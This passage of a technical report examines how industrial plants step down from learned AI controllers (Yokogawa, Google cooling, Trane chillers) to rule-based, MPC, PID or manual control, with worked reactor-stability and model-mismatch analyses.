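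Yokogawa's accounts differ on how much the policy has needed to change. The 2023 press release states that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The customer story describes a new, more stable version that began operating after the shutdown in April 2022, and Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* also reports that engineers refined the model then. The difference matters for planning a step-down because, if a policy needs revising after each major shutdown, the plant needs another way to run the column until the revised policy is ready.

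### AI control inside the DCS

On 17 November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) announced CENTUM R7.02, a new version of its DCS with functions called AI Control and AI Estimation. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news digest written by AI agents, reports that this version went on sale two days later with AI Control as a standard function. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants could get learned control through an upgrade instead of a separate project.

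AI Control runs as a block in the field control station, the controller that also executes the PID loops, and operators monitor it like a PID loop from their usual screens. Yokogawa's equipment list for the 2022 test included a software package for exchanging data between the DCS and other programs, which suggests that the policy ran on a separate computer. In that setup, the policy can lose its connection, and the plant then has to step down even though the DCS is healthy. Running the policy inside the station removes this cause of stepping down, but a fault that stops the whole station would stop both the policy and the PID loops unless a backup station takes over.

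Showing the policy like a PID loop also has a drawback. Switching an ordinary loop to manual leaves operators with one valve to manage, but switching off an AI block may leave them with several valves that the policy had been moving together, as at Yokkaichi.

Yokogawa's 2022 press release also lists two other uses of AI in plant control. Where PID loops already work, an AI can enter their setpoints in place of the operator, and the loops would remain if it stopped. An AI can also suggest setpoints for a person to consider, in which case losing it removes only the advice. So knowing that a plant "uses AI control" is not enough to tell what it would fall back to.

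AI Estimation runs on a separate station and calculates a concentration or product quality in real time from temperatures, pressures and flows. Failures in this kind of calculation, often called a soft sensor, can spread to lower control layers. If a PID loop uses the same estimate as the learned policy, switching from the policy to the PID loop doesn't help when the estimate is wrong.

Yokogawa has also used FKDPP at a larger site. Yokogawa (2025) announced that it and the Saudi oil company Aramco had commissioned multiple AI control agents at a major gas facility. CambiaPLC's *Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco Achieve Breakthrough with Autonomous AI Control*, a post by an equipment reseller and so weak evidence, identifies the site as the Fadhili gas plant. It says the agents were trained in simulation, validated, and then connected to the CENTUM system and the plant's existing safety equipment.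 The safety equipment can shut the plant down, but it can't keep the plant running after an agent stops. Unlike the Yokkaichi column, this site has several agents, so its fallback also depends on whether the others can carry on when operators switch one off. An agent trained alongside the others may depend on their behaviour as much as on the plant's.

The German chemical company Evonik and the engineering company Siemens are at an earlier stage. Evonik's Henrik Hahn told Chemical Processing that new functions at first only observe or advise, and later act on the plant within defined safety boundaries. Evonik prefers to validate them where it operates several comparable plants. This would also help with fallback, because a procedure that works at one plant would probably need only small changes at the next.

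### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and its AI company DeepMind moved from advising data centre operators on cooling to controlling it directly. Their 2016 system recommended settings, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. In the 2018 system, a cloud program reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sends the best permitted actions to the data centre. The local control system checks these actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

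Operators can return control to the conventional system whenever they choose, and control returns automatically if the AI violates a safety constraint. Gamble and Gao describe a backup of rules and heuristics that run on site. They also describe automatic failover to a "neutral state", with a smooth transfer that prevents sudden changes.

They don't explain what the neutral state is or how long the plant stays there. It may be a fixed set of cautious settings that the plant adopts before the rules take over, so that the rules always start from a familiar operating point. Or the rules may take over immediately from wherever the AI left the equipment, and "neutral" may mean only that the AI no longer has any influence. In that case, a smooth transfer would prevent a jolt at the start, but the rules would still have to handle an unfamiliar operating point.

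Google reduced this difficulty by restricting the AI to a narrower operating range and accepting smaller energy savings. The closer the AI stays to ordinary conditions, the more likely the rules can take over without trouble. But Google also planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. Wider limits let the AI save more energy, but unless someone tests the old rules at the new limits, there is weaker evidence that they will still work.

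The reported improvement in cooling efficiency over historical performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Even within the narrow limits, the AI found conditions that operators weren't used to. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal.

Stepping down is fairly safe when the cooling water is colder. If the water is 2°C below its upper limit and warms by 0.2°C per minute while the conventional equipment catches up, the operators have ten minutes before it reaches the limit. They have no time if the optimizer was saving energy by running the water at the limit. Two operating points can therefore be equally unfamiliar and save the same energy but leave very different amounts of time for a handover.

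### Two chiller plants

Google and DeepMind later worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, on two plants that make chilled water for air conditioning. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. A learned agent chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and flows, and how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

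The fallback was the sequence of operations, a rule-based program that decides when to switch equipment on and off and which setpoints to give it. This program controlled each plant by default. The agent could send recommendations, but the plant ignored them until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control could then return to the rules for several reasons:

- The agent violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount.
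- The agent found no permitted action, because of a software bug or because its constraints contradicted each other.
- Trane or the research team was uncomfortable with a recommendation and disabled the agent by hand. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume.

The second reason was conflicts among the agent's constraints, which had little to do with the condition of the plant. The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measurements, and facility managers had never had to write down such a list before. Some combinations left the agent no permitted action. Luo and colleagues traced the conflicts and worked with Trane to correct them. Missing or faulty sensor readings also caused trouble, and the team sometimes discovered them only after noticing that the building system had "kicked out" the agent.

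These triggers, like Google's, respond mainly to the AI's own performance. A Simplex architecture would also check whether the fallback could still recover the plant, but none of the conditions that Luo and colleagues list does.

To compare the agent with the rules fairly, Luo and colleagues alternated them daily for three months at each site, so the rules were never out of use for long. The agent used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the rules before the trials, so the agent might save more at an average plant, and its fallback was in better condition than many plants' would be.

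Luo and colleagues discarded the data from the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other. This was sensible for measuring energy use, but it excluded the hours that matter most for a step-down, and they do not report temperatures or constraint violations separately for those hours.

The description of the plant suggests why a handover takes time. The rules kept the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers, at a fixed temperature setpoint. The agent often chose a lower one, which made the towers work harder and the chillers less. When the rules take over, the towers slow down, the condenser water warms, and the chillers use more power for the same cooling.

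Switching chillers on and off takes longer still. The chillers could not cycle more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, the controller had to know that the others could meet demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues left this decision to hand-written rules and used the learned model for settings that needed only 5 to 15 minutes of foresight. That division also makes the agent easier to remove. If the agent controlled the switching and had just turned off a chiller to save energy, the rules that replaced it might have to get through a hot afternoon without that chiller, assuming the equipment enforced the same two-hour limit.

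One of the agent's strategies shows why the fallback should calculate new setpoints instead of keeping the last ones. In one plant, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the common supply pipe, where the water had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which delivered water at 45°F.

| After the agent stops | Chiller setpoint | Water in the supply pipe |
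|---|---|---|
| Rules set the chiller to 45°F | 45°F | 43°F, colder than necessary |
| Last setpoint stays in place | 47°F | 45°F, at the limit |
| Last setpoint stays, and a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor | 47°F | 47°F, above the limit |

In the first case, the plant wastes some energy. In the third, the plant violates the limit after a routine repair because the agent is no longer running to detect the change and lower the setpoint. The last row is plausible, since Luo and colleagues saw a large jump in the readings when someone recalibrated chiller sensors.

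The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was already near its capacity. Stepping down on such a day sacrifices little of the energy saving, but the plant also has the least spare capacity to correct a bad handover.

### Where the public evidence stops

Every one of these accounts that describes a fallback describes a single step down, either to rules or to ordinary DCS operation.

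| System | What takes over | Who or what triggers it | Reported use of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Operators setting two valves by hand | An operator | No takeover in the 35-day test |
| Google data centres | On-site rules; a neutral state after a violation | An operator, or a constraint violation | No number of failovers given |
| Trane chiller plants | Rule-based sequence of operations | Either company, a constraint violation, or no permitted action | Every second day, plus an unstated number of unplanned exits |

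None of the published accounts documents the full sequence of fallbacks from a learned optimizer to linear MPC, then PID, then a human operator, or a test in which linear MPC takes over at an operating point that a learned optimizer chose. The cooling plants have closed-loop controllers below the rules, since each chiller controls its temperature to its own setpoint, but the accounts don't describe what happens if the rules can't handle the situation either.

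This gap is partly a result of where companies choose to use learned control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told the conference that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well, so it looked for a process that needed frequent action by operators. Luo and colleagues similarly prefer reinforcement learning for buildings because MPC would require creating and maintaining a detailed physical model of each one. In both cases, learned control was attractive because there was no good conventional controller. The companies had less to gain from it in a plant with a well-maintained MPC, which is where the full ladder exists. That could change now that a major DCS includes AI control as standard.

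Nobody appears to have published an account of a learned controller's step-down going badly in an industrial plant. This is weak evidence that step-downs are safe, because suppliers have little reason to advertise failures and the best-known test at a chemical plant never used its fallback. The Trane trials had the most handovers. They alternated daily for three months at two sites, which gives at most about 90 planned changes from the agent to the rules. Even if all 90 went perfectly, which Luo and colleagues don't state, the failure rate could still be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.033)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

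That calculation also treats planned and unplanned step-downs alike. The planned step-downs in the trials followed a calendar, so most probably happened while the sensors worked and the agent was behaving normally. An unplanned exit is more likely to coincide with a faulty sensor, an unusual load or a constraint the plant has already violated. The fallback then starts from a worse position and may rely on the same faulty sensor.

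## What it means for a controller to hold an operating point

A controller holds an operating point if it can bring the plant from its current state to that point and keep it there through ordinary disturbances, all within its input range. This requires meeting four conditions, each with its own test.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| A steady state exists within the input limits | Set all rates of change to zero, solve for the inputs, and compare them with their limits |
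| The closed loop (plant and controller together) is stable near the point | Linearize the closed loop and check that every eigenvalue has a negative real part |
| The present state lies in the controller's stability region | Calculate the region in advance and compare the current state with it |
| Enough input range is left to reject disturbances | Solve for the inputs again with the worst expected feed, weather or fouling |

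An eigenvalue here is the rate at which a small deviation grows or dies away. A positive real part means growth.

### A reactor with three steady states

A small stirred reactor can show all four tests. Feed containing reactant A flows in, a stirrer keeps the contents uniform, and liquid flows out at the same rate. Reactant A turns into product and releases heat, which a cooling jacket removes. The teaching notebooks *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor* and *Simulation of an Exothermic CSTR* use nearly the same numbers, from an example in the textbook by Seborg and colleagues.

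| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | q | 100 L/min |
| Volume | V_R | 100 L |
| Feed concentration | cAf | 1 mol/L |
| Feed temperature | Tf | 350 K |
| Rate constant factor | k0 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per minute |
| Activation temperature | E/R | 8750 K |
| Heat released | −ΔH | 5 × 10⁴ J/mol |
| Density times heat capacity | ρcp | 239 J/(L K) |
| Heat transfer to jacket | UA | 5 × 10⁴ J/(min K) |

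One balance counts the moles of A and the other counts heat:

V_R dcA/dt = q (cAf − cA) − V_R k cA

V_R ρcp dT/dt = q ρcp (Tf − T) + (−ΔH) V_R k cA + UA (Tc − T)

with k = k0 exp(−E/(RT)). Here cA is the concentration of A in the reactor, T the reactor temperature and Tc the coolant temperature, which is the only input. Dividing through and inserting the numbers gives, per minute,

dcA/dt = 1 − cA − k cA

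dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209.2 k cA + 2.092 (Tc − T)

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) train policies on this reactor in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* and let the coolant temperature vary between 285 and 315 K. The calculations below use the same limits.

### Does a steady state exist within the limits?

With both rates at zero, the first balance gives cA = 1/(1 + k), so the conversion, the fraction of A that has reacted, is k/(1 + k). The second then gives the coolant temperature that a chosen reactor temperature requires:

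Tc = T − [209.2 k/(1 + k) + 350 − T] / 2.092

At 350 K, E/(RT) is exactly 25 and k is 1.00 per minute, so half of A reacts. The reaction heats the liquid at 104.6 K per minute, and the feed neither heats nor cools it because it is also at 350 K. The coolant must be 104.6/2.092 = 50.0 K colder than the reactor, so its temperature must be 300.0 K.

At 325 K, k is only 0.146 per minute and the conversion is 12.8%. The reaction heats the reactor by 26.7 K per minute and the warm feed adds another 25.0 K per minute, so the coolant must be 51.7/2.092 = 24.7 K colder than the reactor, or 300.3 K.

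The base case in this example is 325 K, a cool and unproductive point that any operator could run. The learned optimizer has set the target at 350 K, where the reactor makes almost four times as much product from the same feed. Both points need a coolant temperature in the middle of the permitted range, so they pass the test for a steady state.

An equipment fault can make an operating point impossible to hold. In *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems*, Gandhi and Mhaskar simulate a reactor whose target operating point needs 10 kJ/s of heating. When the heating valve fails shut, no combination of the remaining inputs makes the target a steady state, so no controller could hold it, however well tuned. Fouling or a loss of cooling water can have the same effect in a real plant.

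A plant can also have more than one steady state for the same inputs. With the coolant at exactly 300 K, the reactor has three, near 324.5, 350 and 370 K.

### Is the plant stable near the point?

To test stability, replace the balances by their linear approximation around the steady state. For small deviations in concentration and temperature, the matrix of rates is

A = [ −(1 + k), −h ; 209.2 k, −3.092 + 209.2 h ], with h = k cA E/(RT²)

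The term 209.2 h is the extra heating, in K per minute, that a one-degree rise in temperature causes by speeding up the reaction, and 3.092 is the extra cooling it causes through the feed and the jacket.

At the base case, h = 0.01056 and the matrix is [ −1.146, −0.0106 ; 30.57, −0.882 ]. A one-degree rise in temperature adds 2.21 K per minute of heating and 3.09 K per minute of cooling. The eigenvalues, the roots of λ² + 2.028 λ + 1.334 = 0, are −1.01 ± 0.55i per minute, so deviations die away with a mild oscillation even if the coolant is left unchanged.

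At 350 K, h = 0.0357 and the matrix is [ −2.000, −0.0357 ; 209.2, 4.379 ]. A one-degree rise now adds 7.47 K per minute of heating but still only 3.09 K per minute of cooling. The characteristic equation is λ² − 2.379 λ − 1.287 = 0, and its solutions are +2.83 and −0.45 per minute.

| Reactor temperature | Coolant | Conversion | Eigenvalues (per minute) | With constant coolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
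| 325.0 K (base case) | 300.3 K | 13% | −1.01 ± 0.55i | Stable |
| 350.0 K (optimizer's choice) | 300.0 K | 50% | +2.83 and −0.45 | Unstable |
| 369.7 K | 300.0 K | 79% | 1.36 ± 1.54i | Unstable, oscillating |

The optimizer's operating point is open-loop unstable, so the plant moves away from it when the inputs stay constant. The unstable part of a deviation doubles every 15 seconds.

LearnChemE's *Multiple steady states in a non isothermal CSTR* gives the general rule that the middle of three steady states is unstable and any disturbance sends the reactor towards one of the others. In this reactor the hot state is unstable too, which makes the departure from the middle state more violent. If the reactor starts one degree above the middle state and the coolant stays at 300 K, the full balances give a peak of about 430 K roughly a minute later. By then the reactor has consumed nearly all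 its A, so it cools past the two hotter steady states and ends near 324.5 K. If it starts one degree below the middle state, it cools to 324.5 K without the spike.

The base case and the optimizer's point need almost the same coolant temperature, 300.3 and 300.0 K, so an operator who sees the right coolant temperature cannot conclude that the reactor will stay at 350 K. Manual control with a fixed valve passes the stability test at the base case but fails it at 350 K. An operator correcting the temperature by hand would have to respond within seconds, again and again.

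With a feedback controller in place, the same test uses the eigenvalues of the plant and controller together, including the controller's integral term. The next two sections apply it to linear MPC and to PID loops. A positive eigenvalue in the plant doesn't rule out feedback control. Several papers use 350 K and half conversion as a standard target for controllers, including *Ensuring Stability in Networked Systems with Nonlinear MPC for Continuous Time Systems* (2012).

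### Is the present state close enough?

Eigenvalues describe only small deviations, and they don't show how small a deviation must be for them to apply. In one start-up in *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*, for example, the tank is full of unreacted feed and the coolant is at 290 K. The reactor settles if it starts at 341 K but runs away if it starts at 342 K.

A controller's stability region is the set of states from which it brings the plant to its target within its input limits. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a closely related set, the states from which a backup controller can keep a vehicle safe. If the backup only brakes, with deceleration a, it can safely take over at speed v as long as the stopping distance v²/(2a) is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

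For an unstable plant, the input limits set an outer boundary that no controller can beat. Mahmood (2020), in *Lyapunov-based Control of Nonlinear Processes Systems*, calls the states inside it the null-controllable region. A rough version for the reactor needs only the linear model. The combination

s = (T − 350) + 43.3 (cA − 0.5)

separates out the unstable part of a deviation, because it obeys ds/dt = 2.83 s + 2.09 (Tc − 300). The coolant can move 15 K either way, which is worth 31.4 K per minute. Once s exceeds 31.4/2.83 = 11.1, even the coldest coolant cannot stop it growing. At half conversion, this would allow the reactor to be 11 K too hot.

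The true limit is tighter than the linear bound. In the full balances, with the coolant at its coldest, 285 K, the temperature starts to fall at once from 355 K at half conversion. From 360 K, which is still within the linear bound, it rises at 43 K per minute, then accelerates and passes 400 K. The linear model misses this because each further degree speeds up the reaction more than the one before.

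Temperature alone also doesn't determine whether a controller can recover the reactor. At 352 K and 0.5 mol/L, s is 2 and a good controller recovers easily. At 352 K and 0.8 mol/L, s is 15, and the reactor contains so much unreacted A that it runs away even with the coolant at its lower limit. A controller or operator with only a temperature measurement cannot distinguish these two states.

Different controllers can also recover from different regions of states on the same plant with the same limits. Limon, Alamo and Camacho (2005), in *Enlarging the domain of attraction of MPC controllers*, describe how the region of an MPC grows with the number of moves it plans and the size of the set in which the plan must end. For one unstable linear system, they replaced that fixed final set with a sequence of shrinking sets. The controller could then plan three moves ahead and still recover from every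 state that had previously required eight.

Bo and colleagues found a similar gap with learned policies. They calculated the largest set of states from which coolant temperatures between 285 and 315 K can keep the reactor temperature between 345 and 355 K indefinitely. They then trained 20 policies and started each one 10,000 times from inside this set. On average, the policies failed to keep the reactor inside the set in 8.4% of runs, with individual rates from 0.02% to 13.9%. Every starting state had a move that would have kept the reactor inside, so the failures came from the policies. Even if some controller can hold an operating point, the next one in the fallback sequence may not be able to.

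### Estimating a stability region with a Lyapunov function

Simulating many starting states is slow, and it proves nothing about the states between them. The usual alternative is a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state x a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. Suppose V falls along the plant's path from every state with V(x) ≤ c, except at the target. A path that starts in this set of states, called a level set, can't leave it because V would have to rise, so the path ends at the target. The level set is therefore a safe estimate of the stability region.

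Input limits enter through the rate at which V changes. In the form that Gandhi and Mhaskar use, with one input u measured from its steady value,

dV/dt = a(x) + b(x) u

where a(x) is the change that the plant causes by itself and b(x) the influence of the input. If u can go up to umax in either direction, the controller can make V fall wherever a(x) < umax |b(x)|. The estimate is the largest level set that fits entirely inside those states. Using all of those states instead would be a mistake, because a path can leave them while V is still falling and then find itself where the input is too weak.

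For the reactor, a second combination, r = (T − 350) + 135.3 (cA − 0.5), captures the part of the deviation that dies away by itself. A simple choice is

V = s² + 0.05 r²

The weight on r² must be below 0.16. With a larger weight, there would be states arbitrarily close to the target where V rises and the coolant cannot affect its rate of change. In the full nonlinear balances, setting the coolant to whichever limit helps makes V fall throughout the set V ≤ 47. As the set is enlarged, the first state where neither limit makes V fall is on the hot side, near 0.40 mol/L and 361 K. At half conversion, r and s both equal T − 350, so the set covers temperatures from 343.3 to 356.7 K, where 1.05 (T − 350)² ≤ 47.

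Those figures assume a controller that can switch the coolant from one limit to the other instantly. A real jacket takes time to change temperature, and an ordinary PID loop or MPC has its own, usually smaller, region of states from which it can return the plant to the operating point.

On the hot side, the estimate is nearly as good as it can be, because control of the reactor is lost at 360 K. On the cold side, it is much too cautious. At half conversion and 340 K, V is 105, which is far outside the set, but with 315 K coolant the reactor warms while A builds up and is back inside the set within 20 seconds. The estimate excludes such states because an ellipse centred on the target extends equally far in opposite directions, so the limit on the hot side also restricts the cold side.

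Estimates of this kind are conservative. They require V to fall at every moment, although a plant can recover along a path on which V rises for a while. The worst state on the boundary determines c for the whole set. The shape of V is also a guess made for convenience, usually a quadratic form xᵀPx, whose level sets are ellipses. Balestrino, Caiti and Grammatico object to quadratic functions for reactors because the limits on temperature and concentration form a region with straight sides, and an ellipse does not show whether the plant can recover from much of that region.

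A test by Rajhans and Gupta (2021), in *Nonlinear Controller Design with Prediction Horizon Time Reduction*, shows how much the guess matters. They linearized a different reactor at an unstable point, chose feedback gains and solved a matrix equation for P. They then found the largest ellipse on which the feedback stayed within the input limits, and shrank it step by step until their condition on V held everywhere inside. With an older recipe for P, the ellipse had an area of 0.00015 in dimensionless units. With a more flexible recipe and the same feedback gains, the area was 0.0067, about 45 times as large, although only the proof had changed. Changing the gains as well made it 412 times as large. A small certified region may therefore reflect a poor V as much as a weak controller.

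Newer methods try to recover the lost area. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) starts with a small ellipse from the linear model and enlarges c as long as a computer can verify that V falls. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to the quadratic form, so the level sets can take other shapes, and uses a solver to prove the result. Digital controllers act in steps, so the plant could leave the verified area between two samples. To prevent this, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) finds every state just outside the verified area that the plant could reach in one step, and keeps c below the smallest V among them.

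For a step-down, a conservative estimate errs on the safe side. If the model is right, the lower layer can recover from any state inside the level set, and it may also be able to recover from some states outside it. The plant will therefore sometimes give up a good operating point that the lower layer could have held. The estimate depends on the model, and no choice of V protects against a heat transfer coefficient that has fallen since it was measured.

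### Is there enough input left?

A controller may be holding its point comfortably and have no room for the next disturbance. *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking* (2023) tests the same type of reactor with feed that varies by up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K. Solving the steady-state balances at those extremes gives the coolant temperatures that the reactor would need:

| Feed | To hold 325 K | To hold 350 K |
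|---|---|---|
| 1.1 mol/L at 352 K | 298.1 K | 294.0 K |
| 1.0 mol/L at 350 K | 300.3 K | 300.0 K |
| 0.9 mol/L at 348 K | 302.5 K | 306.0 K |

The optimizer's point needs almost three times as much coolant range as the base case. Limits of 285 and 315 K are wide enough for both. But suppose that on a hot day the chilled water system cannot deliver coolant below 295 K. At 350 K, the steady state still exists, the loop is still stable and the present state is still recoverable. When the strong, warm feed arrives, the reactor needs coolant at 294.0 K but gets it at 295 K. The controller is stuck at its limit and can no longer respond to the reactor temperature, so the reactor runs away from a point it had been holding. The 295 K limit would not have affected the base case.

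The disturbance also lowers the largest recoverable s, from 11.1 to 8.8 by the linear bound. Strong, warm feed pushes s up by 6.3 per minute, which offsets a fifth of the 31.4 per minute by which the coldest coolant can push it down.

Bo and colleagues recalculated their set of holdable states for disturbances of this size and got a smaller set of similar shape. They then ran a supervisor that corrected any policy move that would take the reactor out of the smaller set. The reactor stayed inside in all 10,000 runs when the supervisor accounted for the worst disturbance, but left in 28 runs when the supervisor assumed no disturbance. That is a low rate for a simulation, but a plant makes far more than 10,000 decisions a year.

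An economic objective makes the shortage more likely because it pushes the plant towards its limits. In *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking*, the controller must keep a reactor between 348 and 352 K. Without an economic goal, it held the temperature in the middle of the zone, and feed variations did no harm. When it also had to minimise unreacted A, it moved the temperature to the edge of the zone, and the variations kept pushing it out. Narrowing the zone in the controller's calculation by about half a degree on each side fixed this, but the resulting temperature was slightly less profitable.

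Engineers can do most of the work for these four tests long before a step-down. Gandhi and Mhaskar point out that they can calculate the possible steady states and their stability regions offline, but can only check whether the plant is inside the region when the fault occurs. In their simulation, small differences determined whether it was. After the heating valve failed, the controller held the reactor at a temporary point until a repair eight minutes later. The controller could return the reactor to its target from 0.93 kmol/m³ and 393 K, but not from 1.05 kmol/m³ and 396 K, even with every valve working again.

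## Linear MPC models away from the data they were identified on

In a plant with all four layers, linear MPC takes over first from a learned optimizer. It computes its moves with a model that engineers built from tests around normal operation. It can hold the optimizer's operating point only if that model still describes the plant well enough there.

### From plant test to moves

Engineers run the plant tests by making small disturbances while the unit is near its usual conditions. Most commercial packages use either a series of steps or a signal that jumps between levels at irregular intervals, according to Qin and Badgwell. Software then fits a model to the differences between the recorded values and the usual ones, called deviation variables.

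Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015) write in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that practitioners commonly model each input-output pair with only a gain, a time constant and a delay. Practitioners accept some model-plant mismatch because someone who isn't a control specialist can then judge whether the three numbers are plausible. Forbes and colleagues also point out that the experiments that produce the best data tend to push the plant past its operating limits. Plants therefore have good reason to keep tests small, so the model describes only a small operating region.

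For the reactor in the previous section, a step test at the base case of 325 K would give a steady-state gain of +1.8, meaning that the reactor ends up 1.8 K warmer if the coolant stays 1 K warmer. The linear balances give the same gain, 2.092 × 1.146/1.334. At the optimizer's 350 K, they give 2.092 × 2.000/(−1.287) = −3.25. No step test could measure this gain, because the reactor does not stay at 350 K when the coolant temperature is constant. After a 1 K step down in coolant temperature, the reactor would settle near 323 K, and software that fitted a step response to the record would report a gain of about +27.

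While running, the MPC predicts the outputs, corrects the predictions with the latest measurement and plans its moves. Many industrial versions also calculate steady-state targets before planning the moves. This extra calculation looks for the cheapest final inputs us and outputs ys that satisfy

ys = y∞ + b + G (us − u), with us and ys within their limits

where y∞ is the predicted final output if the inputs u stay as they are, b is the bias correction and G is the matrix of steady-state gains. The table follows the base-case model through these steps after a switch at 350 K, with the coolant at 300.0 K.

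| Step | Result with the base-case model | Behaviour of the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 325 + 1.8 × (300.0 − 300.3) = 324.5 K | Its temperature is 350 K |
| Bias correction | Adds 25.5 K to every future prediction | The level is now right, but the gain is still wrong |
| Target for a new setpoint of 348 K | Coolant must end 1.1 K colder | Coolant must end 0.6 K warmer |
| Move plan | Each move takes full effect in about four minutes | A small deviation grows 17-fold in one minute |

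Starting the MPC from the current coolant temperature avoids a jump at the switch (see "Transferring control without a jolt"), but it doesn't correct any of these errors.

### Gains of the wrong size

If the simple MPC that lets the plant settle between moves now has no penalty on large moves, each move turns an error e into e(1 − G/g), where g is the model gain and G is the true gain. The error shrinks slowly if the plant responds more weakly than the model, and grows with every move if the plant responds more than twice as strongly.

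The reactor reaches that limit soon after it leaves the base case.

| Reactor temperature | Steady-state gain | How a small deviation behaves with constant coolant |
|---|---|---|
| 325 K | +1.8 | Dies away at 1.01 per minute |
| 330 K | +3.4 | Dies away at 0.64 per minute |
| 334 K | +12 | Dies away at 0.29 per minute |
| 350 K | −3.25 | Grows at 2.83 per minute |

The gain almost doubles when the temperature rises five degrees above the base case. It grows without limit near 336 K and is negative above that temperature.

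*Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process* (Soesanto, 2024) measured the effect of such mismatch in a detailed simulation of a large vessel that separates bitumen, a heavy oil, from sand. The bitumen floats and the sand sinks. An MPC adjusts three flows to control the level of the interface below the bitumen froth and the density of the slurry at the bottom. At normal throughput, the interface responds about 36% more strongly to dilution water when the ore is rich in bitumen than when it is poor. Soesanto identified a linear state-space model on each of three ore grades and ran each model on all three.

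| Ore in the vessel | Low-grade model | Average-grade model | High-grade model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 770 (6.9) | 828 (6.3) | 1,753 (4.6) |
| Average grade | 550 (6.5) | 389 (6.2) | 603 (3.9) |
| High grade | 6,166 (24.8) | 760 (10.4) | 325 (4.8) |

The first number in each cell is the time-weighted squared error of the interface level, and the bracketed number is the total movement of the dilution water. Using the high-grade model on poor ore roughly doubled the error. Using the low-grade model on rich ore multiplied it by 19 and moved the water five times as much, because the model underestimated the vessel's response and the MPC overreacted. Bias correction made the fluctuations worse because each correction shifted the predictions again.

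These results suggest that if engineers can keep only one fallback model, it should be one identified under the conditions where the plant responds most strongly. Soesanto made the same choice and used the high-grade model as the benchmark in later tests.

The best-fitting model depended on the slurry density as well as the feed, because the density responded differently at different values. When Soesanto lowered the density setpoint into the range typical of poor ore, the low-grade model predicted the density better than the high-grade model, even with rich ore in the vessel. A learned optimizer that changes only setpoints can therefore make a model obsolete without any change in the feed.

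### Responses of the wrong speed

A plant's early response can change greatly between operating points while its steady-state gain changes modestly. *LV-Control of a High-Purity Distillation Column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988) compared two operating points of the same simulated column. At the first, the column drew off 50% of the feed as top product, and both products were 99% pure. At the second, it drew off 55.5%, which lowered the top purity to 90% and the impurity in the bottom product from 1% to 0.2%.

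The steady-state gain from reflux to top purity rose from 0.878 to 1.604, less than the factor of two in the calculation above. But the column's main time constant fell from 194 to 24.5 minutes, so the initial slope of the response, which is the gain divided by the time constant, rose about 14-fold, from 0.0045 to 0.065 per minute. Skogestad and Morari calculated the effect on a PI loop that controls top purity with reflux. With the tuning from the first point, the loop tolerates a delay of 1.93 minutes there but only 0.13 minutes at the second. They expected ordinary valve and measurement lags to make the real loop unstable.

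An MPC that acts on the early part of the response has a similar problem. Someone who checked only the steady-state gains before a step-down would find that they had less than doubled and might wrongly approve the switch.

### A determinant with the wrong sign

An error in the sign of a gain does more damage than an error in its size, and with several inputs it can be hard to notice. Skogestad and Morari give the steady-state gains at the first operating point as

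G = [ 0.878, −0.864 ; 1.082, −1.096 ]

The rows of the matrix are the top purity and the bottom impurity, and the columns are the reflux and the boilup (the vapour that steam generates at the base), both as fractions of the feed flow. Every element is large, and an error of a few percent in any of them looks harmless.

The two inputs have nearly opposite effects, however. To raise the top purity by 0.001 without changing the bottom, the controller must solve two equations, and the solution is to raise reflux by 0.0399 and boilup by 0.0394. The extra reflux alone would raise the purity by 0.035, and the extra boilup cancels almost all of that. The factor of 35 is the relative gain,

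λ = 1 / (1 − g12 g21 / (g11 g22)) = 35.1

The determinant, g11 g22 − g12 g21, is −0.9623 + 0.9348 = −0.0274, a small difference between two much larger numbers. It reaches zero when g11 alone falls by the fraction 1/λ, or 2.9%, from 0.878 to 0.853. Any larger drop reverses the determinant's sign.

Suppose the true value of g11 is 0.850 and the model still has 0.878. The MPC makes the moves above, which should raise the top purity by 0.001, but the purity changes by 0.850 × 0.0399 − 0.864 × 0.0394 = −0.00012. The error is now 12% larger, so the next moves are 12% larger in the same wrong direction. If engineers tune the MPC to make only a tenth of each move, the error still grows by 1.2% per step.

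No tuning can fix this, for a reason that takes only a few lines to prove. Let K be the matrix of rates at which the controller keeps moving the inputs for each unit of lasting error. An exponential e^(st) can persist in the closed loop if

det( sI + G(s) K ) = 0

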